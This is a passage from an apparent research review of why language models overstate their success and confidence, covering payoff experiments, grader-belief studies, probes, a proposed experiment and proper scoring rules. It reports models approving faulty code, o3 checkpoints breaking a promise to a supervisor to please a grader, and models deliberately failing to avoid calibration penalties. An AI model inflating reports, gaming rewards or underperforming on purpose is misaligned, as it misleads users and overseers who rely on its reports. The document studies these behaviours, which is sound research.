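Faulty programs aren't the only influence on the model. For correct programs, "correct" is the right verdict, and training reinforces it. Both kinds of program involve the same two verdicts, so an update from one also affects the other. Bottman and Oblomkov call this coupling and measured it from the gradients, the directions in which each example pushes the model's parameters. Their full condition for a training step to increase honesty is

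*p̃r*/*b* > 1 + κ

where *p̃* is the model's success rate, weighted towards faulty programs on which it still gives both verdicts, and κ is the relative pull from the correct programs. This pull is strong at first and fades as the model settles on its verdicts for correct programs. When *pr*/*b* is only slightly above 1, honesty should therefore fall before it recovers.

The table shows the results for the coder and for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini after 100 training steps, except that Phi's run at 1.25 lasted 200.

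| Model | *pr*/*b* | Faulty programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | before training | 66% | 80% |
| Coder | 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| Coder | 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| Coder | 2 | 74% | 79% |
| Coder | 3 | 93% | 45% |
| Phi | before training | 65% | 74% |
| Phi | 0.95 | 3% | 100% |
| Phi | 1.25 | 49% | 94% |
| Phi | 2 | 66% | 78% |
| Phi | 3 | 87% | 52% |

At 0.95, both models learned to approve nearly everything. At 1.25, the coder's honesty fell to zero and Phi's to 7% before both began to recover. At 3, honesty rose from the start, but the models labeled about half of the correct programs as buggy.

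Coupling also explains this last result. A large reward for finding faults pushes the model towards "buggy" on faulty programs, and some of that push carries over to correct ones. Training on correct programs has the opposite effect, because calling them buggy earns nothing. From couplings measured before training, Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that the push towards "buggy" would be stronger once *pr*/*b* exceeded about 2.2, which fits the results at 2 and 3. In another run at 1.25, they removed the opposing effect by training the coder only on faulty programs. Its honesty no longer dipped, but within 30 steps it called every correct program buggy.

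Across both kinds of program, the coder judged 73% correctly before training, 77% after training at a ratio of 2, and 69% after training at a ratio of 3. The version trained at a ratio of 3 would still score as the most honest on a benchmark that, like OverclaimBench, counts only false claims of success.

These results are strong evidence that payoffs can determine how often a model approves faulty work. With the same starting model and programs, the coder went from approving every faulty program to approving 7%. But Bottman and Oblomkov ran each code condition only once, on small models, and measured verdicts, not stated confidence.

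### How better checking can rescue honesty

A ratio below 1 doesn't always lead to false claims, because training can improve the model's ability to find faults. If *p* rises quickly enough, honest reports start to earn more reward before the model stops making them. The race in the paper's title is between the rise in *p* and the decline in honest reports.

To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov used logic puzzles in which a model decides whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. The unproved claim was that the conclusion follows, and the honest report was that it doesn't, along with a list of every conclusion that does. One scheme rewarded honest reports only if the list was correct. The other rewarded them at random, with a probability equal to the model's starting success rate on these lists. Honest reports received the same average reward under both schemes at the start, but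 only the first scheme gave more reward as the model's lists improved.

At a ratio of 0.95, honesty recovered to between 68% and 85% in all four runs with checking but collapsed in all four with the lottery. The models with checking had improved their success rate from 77% to about 87%, which brought the ratio above 1. At 0.80, honesty collapsed even with checking. The size of the reward alone therefore doesn't determine the outcome, because training can also change the model's success rate.

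The race suggests rewarding honest reports generously at first and then cutting the reward. One model trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3 and stayed at least 89% honest after the ratio dropped to 0.95. Models that trained at 0.95 from the start fell to between 6% and 48% honest before recovering.

The same arithmetic applies to penalties for guessing. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model that could solve 70% of a set of school maths problems, rewarding it with 1 for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know". Always answering would break even at a penalty of 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3, for each wrong answer. The model kept answering when the penalty was about 3, but at about 9 it learned to say "I don't know" to almost everything, including problems it could have solved. A penalty that would suit a model that knows which of its answers are right can make a less discerning model stop answering.

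Finally, Bottman and Oblomkov used a linear probe to examine the puzzle models' internal activity after the models' honesty had collapsed. They had fitted the probe before training to tell whether a conclusion followed. It still usually ranked puzzles whose conclusions followed above those whose conclusions didn't, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, and Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the models were bluffing. But the probe's scores had also shifted towards the false claim that the conclusion followed. At its original cutoff, the probe misclassified 55% to 98% of the puzzles whose conclusions didn't follow. The models had kept the information they needed to tell the cases apart, which fits report inflation, but the shift means that their internal estimates may also have become too optimistic.

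## How can a test separate motivated overconfidence from missing information?

Experimenters separate wishful thinking from honest error in people by changing the reward for a high self-estimate while keeping the evidence the same. Models are in some ways easier to test, because researchers can copy a model, train each copy differently and examine the copies' internal activity. Several recent studies have used parts of this approach, although most were not designed to explain overconfidence.

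### Change the payoff and keep the information

The simplest method is to tell a model what will earn praise. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B the same maths problems with two prompts. One offered praise for hedging when uncertain, and the other for confident, concise answers. The model made four confident mistakes with the first prompt and eight with the second. If missing information alone caused the mistakes, the promise of praise shouldn't matter, but these numbers are too small to rule out chance. The prompts also told the model what tone to use, so it may have been following instructions.

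In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research changed what models believed about their graders without mentioning graders in the prompt. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's graders rewarded finishing a task at all costs, while the company's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

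In early trials, a model that learned only what one authority wanted tended to assume that the others wanted it too. It might then follow the grader's preference to please its users. The documents therefore describe the grader and the leadership as wanting opposite things.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The researchers ran this test on an early and a late checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often the copies broke their promise, in about 300 attempts each.

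| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports.

Later checkpoints might simply be better at absorbing documents. To check this, the researchers also used harmless coding habits, such as using single or double quotation marks. They trained 36 copies of each of four checkpoints and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. As o3's training went on, the copies increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. The results changed much less when the documents set two of these other authorities against each other, although better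 absorption should have affected every pairing.

The method also gave sensible results on models with known habits. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. But the main evidence about o3 comes from a single training run, and training on documents may change a model in unintended ways.

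Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour rather than stated confidence, but researchers could easily adapt the design. One copy of the model would learn that graders reward high confidence and users want caution, and another would learn the reverse. Both would then rate the same finished work. If missing information causes all of the overconfidence, their ratings should match. If the model adjusts its ratings to please the grader, the first copy's should be higher.

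However, matching ratings wouldn't rule out a motive. A model that learned to report 95% confidence because that answer was once rewarded might keep doing so regardless of what it now believes about graders. To detect this habit, researchers have to change the reward during training, as Leng and colleagues did.

### Change the owner and keep the work

A model that can't tell whether some code works should rate it the same whoever wrote it, but a model whose training rewarded it for looking competent might rate the code higher if it wrote the code itself.

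Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested this on ten models. In one experiment, models wrote fixes for software problems and rated how likely each fix was to be correct. They rated the same fixes either in the original conversation or in a new one where the user supplied the code. In the new conversation, ratings separated working fixes from faulty ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated its fix in its next turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in the same response. Ratings were inflated mostly for faulty fixes.

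In one setting, the bias made models five times as likely to approve insecure code when it appeared to be their own. But an AUROC of 0.99 is far above the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for standard reviews of finished fixes. Kaddour's tasks were harder, and when a model can barely recognise a faulty fix, the bias can't reduce its accuracy much further.

Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on the bias. If the model had learned to promote its own work, that label should have been enough. The bias was strongest when the code came from the same model and appeared in its own part of the conversation. A tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written would explain this better. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) similarly found that a model answering questions became more confident in its first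 answer if it could see that answer. Reward might strengthen such a tendency, but neither study varied the reward.

Other studies ask a model to choose between its own answer and another model's. Suppose the model's own answer is wrong, the other is right, and the model chooses its own half the time. Because it has already got the question wrong, it may be unable to tell which answer is right, so its choices could look like favouritism even if there is none.

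Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. They kept the question and the right answer the same, then measured

self-preference = P(judge chooses its own wrong answer) − P(judge chooses the other model's wrong answer)

If the judge is only confused, it should choose the two wrong answers equally often. The table gives results for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The third column is calculated from the other figures.

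| Judge | Chooses its own wrong answer | Chooses another model's wrong answer | Self-preference | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 51.1% | +2.8 points | 173 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 points | 50 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 points | 210 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 points | 58 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 43.2% | 42.3% | +0.9 points | 123 |

Confusion explains almost all of the 43% of these cases in which Gemma would seem to favour itself without the control. Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

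The remaining 10.4% is an average over very different models. Some small models preferred other models' mistakes, while the largest Qwen and Llama models clearly preferred their own on MMLU. Part of that preference may be honest error, because whatever led a model to a wrong answer can also make the answer look right when the model judges it. Roytburg and colleagues got consistent results using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. This makes honest error a less likely explanation, although the supporting arguments could still differ.

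The control shows that we can't take a model's preference for its own answers as evidence of a motive without checking how it treats equally bad answers from others. It doesn't weaken the findings of Khullar and colleagues, because their models rated identical code in both conditions.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 judges on answers that two other models had scored as about equal in quality. Eight judges significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly favoured other models' answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat consistently chose its own answer in 74% of comparisons, against a baseline of 43% for answers by other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%, against a baseline of 42%.

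A general push towards self-promotion should have made most judges favour themselves. But the baseline averages over many models' answers, so it can't correct for a judge's bias towards a particular style. A judge that writes long answers and scores long answers higher will seem to favour itself.

### Compare good news with bad news

A model with a motive to think well of itself might adjust its self-assessment more after successes than after failures, but show no such bias when judging another model's results. A model that only lacks information should weigh successes and failures correctly in both cases.

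Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, found a pattern like this in Claude v1.3. The model repeatedly chose between two imaginary slot machines, each of which paid 50 cents or nothing. From its choices, the researchers inferred how it revised its estimate of a machine's average payout:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (payout − old estimate)

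Here α is the learning rate, which could differ between good and bad surprises. It was 0.87 for payouts better than expected and 0.10 for worse ones. If Claude expected 25 cents from a machine, a win would raise its estimate to about 47 cents, but a loss would lower it only to 22.5 cents.

When the prompt also revealed what the unchosen machine would have paid, Claude learned more from that machine's losses than from its wins. When the prompt said that someone else was playing, Claude learned equally from wins and losses. So Claude seemed to favour evidence that its own choices had been good.

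This can be a sensible way to play. When Schubert and colleagues trained small neural networks from scratch to win as much as possible in these games, all three patterns appeared. A player only has to pick the better machine, which doesn't require accurate estimates of either, and shouldn't leave a good machine after one unlucky loss. This reasoning doesn't justify the same patterns in self-assessment, where the estimate itself has to be accurate.

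Schubert and colleagues never asked Claude for its estimates, and they acknowledge that some other process could explain its choices. For example, a model that tends to repeat its last choice would seem to ignore losses.

Later studies of different tasks found the opposite asymmetry. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, a model received advice that agreed or disagreed with its first answer. It responded to disagreement 2.58 times as strongly as an ideal reasoner would, and to agreement about 1.1 times as strongly. This task is closer to self-assessment than a slot machine task is, and the model doesn't seem to be protecting a high opinion of itself. But training may also teach models to give way when someone disagrees, which could hide a bias towards good news.

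*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) examined models' estimates of patients' risks. Evidence that a patient was getting worse changed the estimates more than matched evidence of improvement did, by 5 points for subtle evidence and 20 points for strong evidence. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how far each estimate could move. But a patient's decline isn't bad news about the model, so this is weak evidence about self-assessment.

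An asymmetry that looks motivated can come from other errors. In *Belief Bias Identification*, Gonzalez-Fernandez (2026) had people estimate the mix of balls in an urn from a series of draws. Fewer of them seemed biased towards outcomes they preferred once the analysis allowed for other errors, especially overreacting to streaks. A test on models should therefore vary the order of successes and failures.

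The test should also use feedback with only one reasonable interpretation. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) points out that the same information can have opposite implications depending on how someone explains it. For example, a failed software test is bad news for a coding agent if its code is wrong, but not if the software test itself is wrong.

Researchers could look for a motive by telling a model how reliable the feedback on its own performance is, as Mobius and colleagues did with students, and comparing its estimate after each result with the one Bayes' rule gives. They would then repeat the test with identical feedback about another model. Barkan and colleagues' coding contracts, which gave models a series of real successes and failures, would be a good starting point.

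### Use contests where the chances must add up

When two sides compete and one must win, their chances add up to 100%, so researchers can detect overconfidence without knowing who should have won. Cho and Koshiyama used the same arithmetic in their paired questions to measure optimism.

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate policy questions over three rounds. After writing each speech, a model privately stated its chance of winning. The table gives the averages for 60 debates in each condition.

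| Condition | After the opening speech | After the closing speech |
|---|---|---|
| Against a different model | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Against a copy of itself | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Against a copy, told its chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Against a copy, with both sides' estimates made public | 63.5% | 74.2% |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended with at least 75% confidence. Two such estimates can both be reasonable because each side stated its confidence before seeing the other's latest speech, although Prasad and Nguyen call this outcome logically impossible. Suppose half of all speeches are good, a good speech always beats a poor one, and speeches of equal quality each win half the time. A debater who knows only that her own speech is good has a 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75% chance of winning, so if both speeches are good, both debaters can honestly say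 75%. But after two poor speeches both should say 25%, so the average over many debates has to be 50%. The evidence of overconfidence is therefore that the models' averages were as high as 83%.

A model's high ratings of its own arguments don't show whether it has mostly seen one side of the case or training rewarded it for sounding sure. In debates against a copy, telling models that their chance of winning was 50% lowered their opening estimates by 14 points. They weren't missing information about their opponents in the other debates against a copy, where the prompts had already described the opponent as equally capable. They may have failed to work out that equal ability means even odds. Some may also have just repeated the 50% figure, but not all did, since GPT-4o-mini opened at 57% on average and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 36%.

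Confidence also rose less over the debate when the prompt asked models to consider why their opponent might win (3 points, compared with 10 to 11 in most other conditions). One-sided thinking therefore probably causes some of the increase. Making the estimates public had no significant effect on opening confidence, unlike the prospect of an interview in Schwardmann and van der Weele's experiment. But only the opponent saw the estimates, and a model had little to gain from impressing it.

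A better test would add a spectator, another copy of the model that reads exactly what one debater has read and predicts the result. Both have the same information, so if the debater is more optimistic than the spectator, taking part must be the cause. Researchers could then check whether training with an appearance reward widens the gap between their predictions.

### Compare internal estimates with reports

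If a model inflates its reports, its internal activity should contain a lower and more accurate estimate. In several recent studies, probes of this activity predicted success better than stated confidence did. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied a model trained with reinforcement learning to forecast world events. Its stated confidence was too high, and probes were much better calibrated. Probes had the same advantage in two other models.

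If a probe is better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, that alone is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because the improvement may come from the marked answers that researchers use to fit the probe. Discrimination, meaning how well the scores separate correct from incorrect answers, is more informative. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes did better on this measure too, with an AUROC 0.09 to 0.15 higher than stated confidence on factual and logic questions.

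Other results give less support to the idea that models know when they are wrong. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, the model's internal activity predicted correctness no better than calibrated confidence did (AUROC 0.59 against 0.62). The timing and the type of task may matter. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) cites work that probed models after they had read a question but before they answered. The probes predicted success better than chance on trivia but did worse on maths. A model predicting its own success on a maths problem may therefore have little accurate information to hide.

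A probe can also detect something related to failure without predicting failure. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted mistakes in the earlier steps of arithmetic problems. In all five model setups they tested, a probe detected the planted mistake almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98. But the same probe was close to chance at predicting whether the mistake would make the final answer wrong. So evidence that a model registered a mistake isn't enough to conclude that it expected to fail.

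Researchers can sometimes find information missing from a model's answers without using a probe. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model whose yes-or-no answers suggested that it couldn't recognise valid logical conclusions. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" gave an AUROC of 0.887. Most of the information had therefore reached the output and was lost only when the model chose a word. Researchers should check token probabilities before they describe information as hidden inside a model.

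A gap between internal signals and reports doesn't require a motive either. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had been trained only to predict text. One probe predicted the model's actual accuracy and another predicted its stated confidence, and the two relied on almost unrelated patterns of activity. Reward can't have caused this separation, because the model had not yet gone through post-training.

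Measuring the gap before and after training with an appearance reward would give more useful evidence. If reports rise while the internal signal stays the same, the reward has probably caused report inflation. If both rise, it may have distorted the model's beliefs. Researchers should fit the probe before training and leave it unchanged, as Bottman and Oblomkov did, because a new probe could hide the distortion by learning to correct for it. But a frozen probe can stop working if training rearranges the model's internal activity, so they should also check whether the model's decisions change.

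### A proposed experiment

No study described here varies both the reward for confidence and the information a model has about its abilities. The following experiment is a proposal, and its figures are assumptions.

Researchers would start from a single checkpoint trained without reinforcement learning, since earlier rewards might have inflated its confidence. They would train several copies on the same tasks, ask each for its confidence, and give every copy the same reward for each correct answer. Half the copies would also earn a bonus that rises with stated confidence, whether or not the answer is correct. The rest would get random bonuses of the same average size. A formula should set the bonus, because a judge might also reward length or style.

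Each copy would then predict its success on new tasks, some easy and some hard. It would make each prediction twice, in separate conversations. One conversation would include its results on 100 similar tasks of the same difficulty, and the other would list those tasks without the results.

Suppose every copy succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. If missing information is a problem, a copy without its record gives estimates that average 75% on easy tasks and 45% on hard ones, halfway between its true success rate and a prior of 60%. With the record, it gives the true rate. If there is a motive, the bonus for confidence adds 10 points to every estimate. The table shows the overconfidence each explanation predicts, in points, with easy tasks first.

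| Bonus for confidence | Track record | Missing information only | Motive only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Withheld | −15 / +15 | 0 / 0 | −15 / +15 |
| No | Given | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Yes | Withheld | −15 / +15 | +10 / +10 | −5 / +25 |
| Yes | Given | 0 / 0 | +10 / +10 | +10 / +10 |

Results from hard tasks alone could mislead us. A copy trained with the bonus might be 25 points overconfident when tested without its record, even though the reward caused only 10 of those points. Copies trained without the bonus would still be 15 points overconfident in the same test. Giving both groups their records should remove those 15 points and leave the 10 caused by the reward.

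The track record might shrink the effect of the bonus without eliminating it, as clearer evidence reduced wishful thinking in Mayraz's experiment. That would still count as motivated overconfidence, but better feedback would partly remedy it. If no group responds to its record, the models may be unable to use it, and the experiment would provide little evidence about missing information. Researchers could check this by giving the models another system's record and asking them to predict that system's success.

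The experiment should also test whether the bonus changes what the models do. Each copy could accept or decline tasks for a stated gain or loss, without first writing down its confidence. A copy trained with the bonus should make the same choices as one trained without it if the bonus inflated only its reports, but should accept too many hard tasks if the bonus distorted its beliefs. Researchers could also change the description of the grader to check whether the models have learned to please it.

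### How many tasks would it take?

The experiment should be able to detect a difference of five points, which is about the size of the effects in the best human studies. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tasks is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × variance / 0.05²

The variance here is of the difference between two copies' errors. An error is stated confidence minus the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). Suppose stated confidence has a standard deviation of 20 points and is unrelated to success. The variance of one copy's errors is then 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2² = 0.25 on hard tasks and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2² = 0.13 on easy tasks.

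If the copies attempt different tasks, their variances add, so the test needs 7.85 × 0.50/0.0025 = 1,570 hard tasks per copy. Giving both copies the same tasks reduces this number because the copies will often fail on the same ones. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference falls to 0.25, and 785 tasks are enough.

Researchers could also have both copies assess the same finished answers, written by the starting checkpoint. The answers' results then cancel out, leaving only the difference in stated confidence. If that difference has a standard deviation of 20 points, 126 answers are enough. But the copies would no longer be assessing their own work, so this works better as an additional test than as a replacement.

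| Design | Hard tasks | Easy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks for each copy | 1,570 per copy | about 820 per copy |
| Same tasks for both copies | 785 | about 410 |
| Same finished answers for both copies | 126 | 126 |

Researchers would need about twice as many tasks to detect whether showing the model its record changes the bonus's effect by five points, because that test compares two differences. With 100 hard tasks, even a design that gives both copies the same tasks could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more.

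In these figures, each copy stands for its whole training method, but two runs with the same reward can differ by chance. If overconfidence varies between runs with a standard deviation of three points, researchers would need about seven training runs with the bonus and seven without it to detect a five-point difference, even if they added more test tasks.

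## Which scoring rules make honest self-assessment pay?

If a reward for sounding confident can inflate a model's stated confidence, a reward for accurate figures should be able to bring it back down. Developers can build such a reward from a proper scoring rule. The Brier rule charges a model the squared error of its figure. If the model states confidence *c* and its true chance of success is *p*, it loses (1 − *c*)² when it succeeds and *c*² when it fails. On average,

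expected penalty = *p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*²

= (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Only the first term of the second line depends on *c*, and it is smallest when *c* = *p*, so the rule is proper. A model with a 60% chance of success has an average loss of 0.24 if it states 60% and 0.33 if it states 90%.

The logarithmic rule gives a reward of log *c* for a success and log(1 − *c*) for a failure. As *c* rises, the expected reward changes at the rate (*p* − *c*)/(*c*(1 − *c*)). This rate is positive below *p* and negative above it, so the expected reward is again highest when the model honestly states *c* = *p*. The two rules differ most near certainty. A model that states 99% and fails loses 0.98 under the Brier rule and 4.6 under the logarithmic rule. At 99.99%, the losses are 1.0 and 9.2. The logarithmic loss has no upper limit.

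### When confidence still earns a bonus

Both proofs assume that the model gains nothing from its figure except the score. Suppose a judge also gives a bonus of *b* × *c* for confidence, and the developer multiplies the Brier penalty by a weight *k*. The expected reward is then

*bc* − *k*(*c* − *p*)² − *kp*(1 − *p*)

Its slope is *b* − 2*k*(*c* − *p*), which is zero at

*c* = *p* + *b*/(2*k*)

With *b* = 0.2 and *k* = 1, the best report is 10 percentage points too high, up to a maximum of 100%. Doubling the penalty would halve the error. Reports below 100% are all raised by the same amount, so they still rank the tasks in the right order, but the model reports 100% for every task it has at least a 90% chance of completing.

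With the logarithmic rule, the same calculation gives

*c* − *p* = (*b*/*k*) × *c*(1 − *c*)

The inflation is largest in the middle of the scale and disappears at the ends. The table uses *b* = 0.2 and *k* = 1 for both rules.

| True chance of success | Best report, Brier rule | Best report, logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 6% |
| 20% | 30% | 24% |
| 60% | 70% | 65% |
| 95% | 100% | 96% |

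The comparison slightly overstates the logarithmic rule's advantage, because its penalty is steeper at the same weight. Around 50% it is twice as steep, so a Brier penalty with *k* = 2 would work equally well there. Near 0% and 100% the logarithmic rule has a real advantage, since no bonus of this kind can make it worth claiming certainty. But as long as confidence earns a bonus, a proper rule only limits inflation, and honesty is not the best policy under either rule.

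### Why the penalty can't simply be raised

The obvious answer is to make *k* very large. The trouble is that a model can also avoid the penalty by failing on purpose. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and there is no bonus for confidence. A model that tries its best and reports honestly earns, on average,

*p* − *kp*(1 − *p*) = *p* × [1 − *k*(1 − *p*)]

If the model instead gives an answer it knows to be wrong and states 0% confidence, its reward is 0. Trying to answer correctly has a lower expected reward than this whenever *p*, the model's chance of solving the question, is below 1 − 1/*k*. That threshold is 50% for *k* = 2 and 75% for *k* = 4, and when *k* is 1 or less, deliberate failure never has the higher expected reward.

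A bonus for confidence raises the limit on *k* slightly, to 1 + *b*, because a model that tries can also state a higher figure and lose little by it. With *b* = 0.2, the developer could raise *k* to 1.2, which still leaves 8.3 points of inflation. Raising *k* and the reward for right answers together reduces the inflation further, but this is equivalent to shrinking the bonus. The remaining inflation depends on the size of the judge's bonus for confidence relative to the developer's reward for right answers.

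*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a more general version of the limit. If the best action is worth at least Δ more than any other, a score smaller than Δ can't change which action the forecaster prefers. On a question with a 1% chance of success, trying is worth only 0.01, so this approach would allow almost no penalty. The Brier rule works with *k* = 1 because its penalty for an honest report shrinks along with the chance of success.

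Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards are safe from deliberate failure. Let *f*(*c*) be the reward for a right answer with confidence *c*, and *g*(*c*) the reward for a wrong one. Their conditions are

*f* ′(*c*)/(*c* − 1) = *g* ′(*c*)/*c* ≤ 0 for every *c*, and *f*(0) ≥ *g*(0)

The equation ensures that honest reports earn the highest expected reward. The first inequality means that higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises the reward for a wrong one. The condition on *f*(0) and *g*(0) requires a right answer to earn at least as much as a wrong one at zero confidence. Together, the inequality and this condition ensure that a right answer earns at least as much at every confidence level, so a better chance of success never lowers the expected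 reward.

For the Brier rule with a reward of 1 for correctness, *f*(0) is 1 − *k* and *g*(0) is 0, which again gives the limit *k* ≤ 1. The logarithmic rule fails at any weight, because log *c* falls without limit as *c* approaches zero. With *k* = 1, a model earns more reward by failing deliberately than by trying when its chance of success is below 65%. Developers can repair the rule by restricting the range of confidence the model can state. For example, a weight of about 0.19 is safe if the model can't state a confidence below 0.5%.

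### What happened when failure paid

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with these rewards, using a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows the trained model's accuracy on two sets of maths problems, BigMath and DeepMath, and on HotpotQA-Modified, whose questions require combining facts from several sources, some of which are missing.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard |
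|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32% | 53% | 63% | 21% |
| Brier rule only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness and Brier, *k* = 1 | 31% | 51% | 63% | 20% |
| Correctness and Brier, *k* = 2 | 32% | 0% | 53% | 10% |
| Correctness and logarithmic, *k* = 1 | 27% | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| Correctness and logarithmic, *k* = 0.19 | 31% | 53% | 63% | 21% |

With no reward for correctness, the model learned to get almost everything wrong. For example, it might answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With *k* = 2, accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as we would expect if the model stopped trying to answer the questions it was least likely to get right.

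The theory predicts when a model is rewarded for giving up better than it predicts how much accuracy the model loses. On the hard BigMath problems, the model's success rate was well below the 50% threshold for *k* = 2, yet its accuracy hardly changed. On DeepMath it gave up on everything, including easy problems that it could have learned to solve more than half the time. Perhaps its success rate was below 50% early in training, so giving up earned more reward than trying, and once it had stopped trying it couldn't discover that it would now succeed. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when a model will learn to fail deliberately.

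### Making overconfidence cost more

A proper rule can still treat overconfidence and underconfidence differently. Tan and colleagues arrange safe rewards on a range from lenient towards overconfidence to lenient towards underconfidence. A correctness-only reward is at the first end because it doesn't penalize any error. The Brier rule with *k* = 1 is in the middle. The other end is a hybrid that gives *c* for a right answer and *c* + log(1 − *c*) for a wrong one.

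Suppose a model's true chance of success is 60%. Under the Brier rule, stating either 80% or 40% lowers its average score by 0.04 compared with stating 60%. Under the hybrid, stating 80% lowers it by 0.077 and stating 40% by 0.038. An honest 60% gets the best average score under both rules, so the difference matters only for a model that can't find the right figure because its capacity is limited or its training is incomplete. Tan and colleagues found that models trained nearer the lenient end of the range were more overconfident, with one exception that they attribute to badly formatted answers.

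There is a good case for leaning towards doubt, because a user who trusts an inflated figure may ship a broken program, while one who sees too low a figure mostly loses time on an extra check. A bonus for confidence also inflates reports less under the hybrid than under the Brier rule where inflation matters most. With *b* = 0.2, the highest-scoring report exceeds the truth by (1 − *p*)/6, which is less than one percentage point when the true chance is 95% and 6.7 points when it is 60%. At 20% it is 13.3 points, more than under the Brier rule, but few users would accept that work anyway.

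The Brier rule and the hybrid both weaken the incentive to attempt hard questions. An attempt with a 20% chance of success is worth 0.20 under a correctness-only reward, 0.04 under the Brier rule at *k* = 1, and 0.02 under the hybrid. On easy DeepMath problems, the model trained with the hybrid got 33% right, compared with 53% for the model trained with the correctness-only reward. Deliberate failure is never advantageous under the hybrid, so the lower accuracy may have come from the small reward for trying.

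### Results in and out of the training domain

Damani and colleagues had proposed the safe combination with *k* = 1 in 2025. They used it to train Qwen2.5-7B on the same questions as in their correctness-only experiment. For comparison, they trained a second model to predict when the correctness-only model was right.

| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, six other sets | ECE | AUROC |
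|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46 points | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, second model gives confidence | 63.0% | 7 points | 0.66 | 53.9% | 24 points | 0.58 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 3 points | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21 points | 0.68 |

The combined reward nearly eliminated calibration error on familiar questions but lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar questions, it removed a little over half of the calibration error. The AUROC is more encouraging, because it stayed at 0.68 on the other sets. A model that had only learned to state lower confidence would have improved its calibration but not its AUROC. On maths problems, the combined reward cut ECE from 26 points to 10.

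Other researchers have found larger losses in accuracy. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and got 54.8% accuracy with the combined reward, compared with 56.9% when they rewarded only correctness. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 52.1% and 59.5%. Damani and colleagues' theorem rules out a trade-off only for the ideal policy, which real training may not find.

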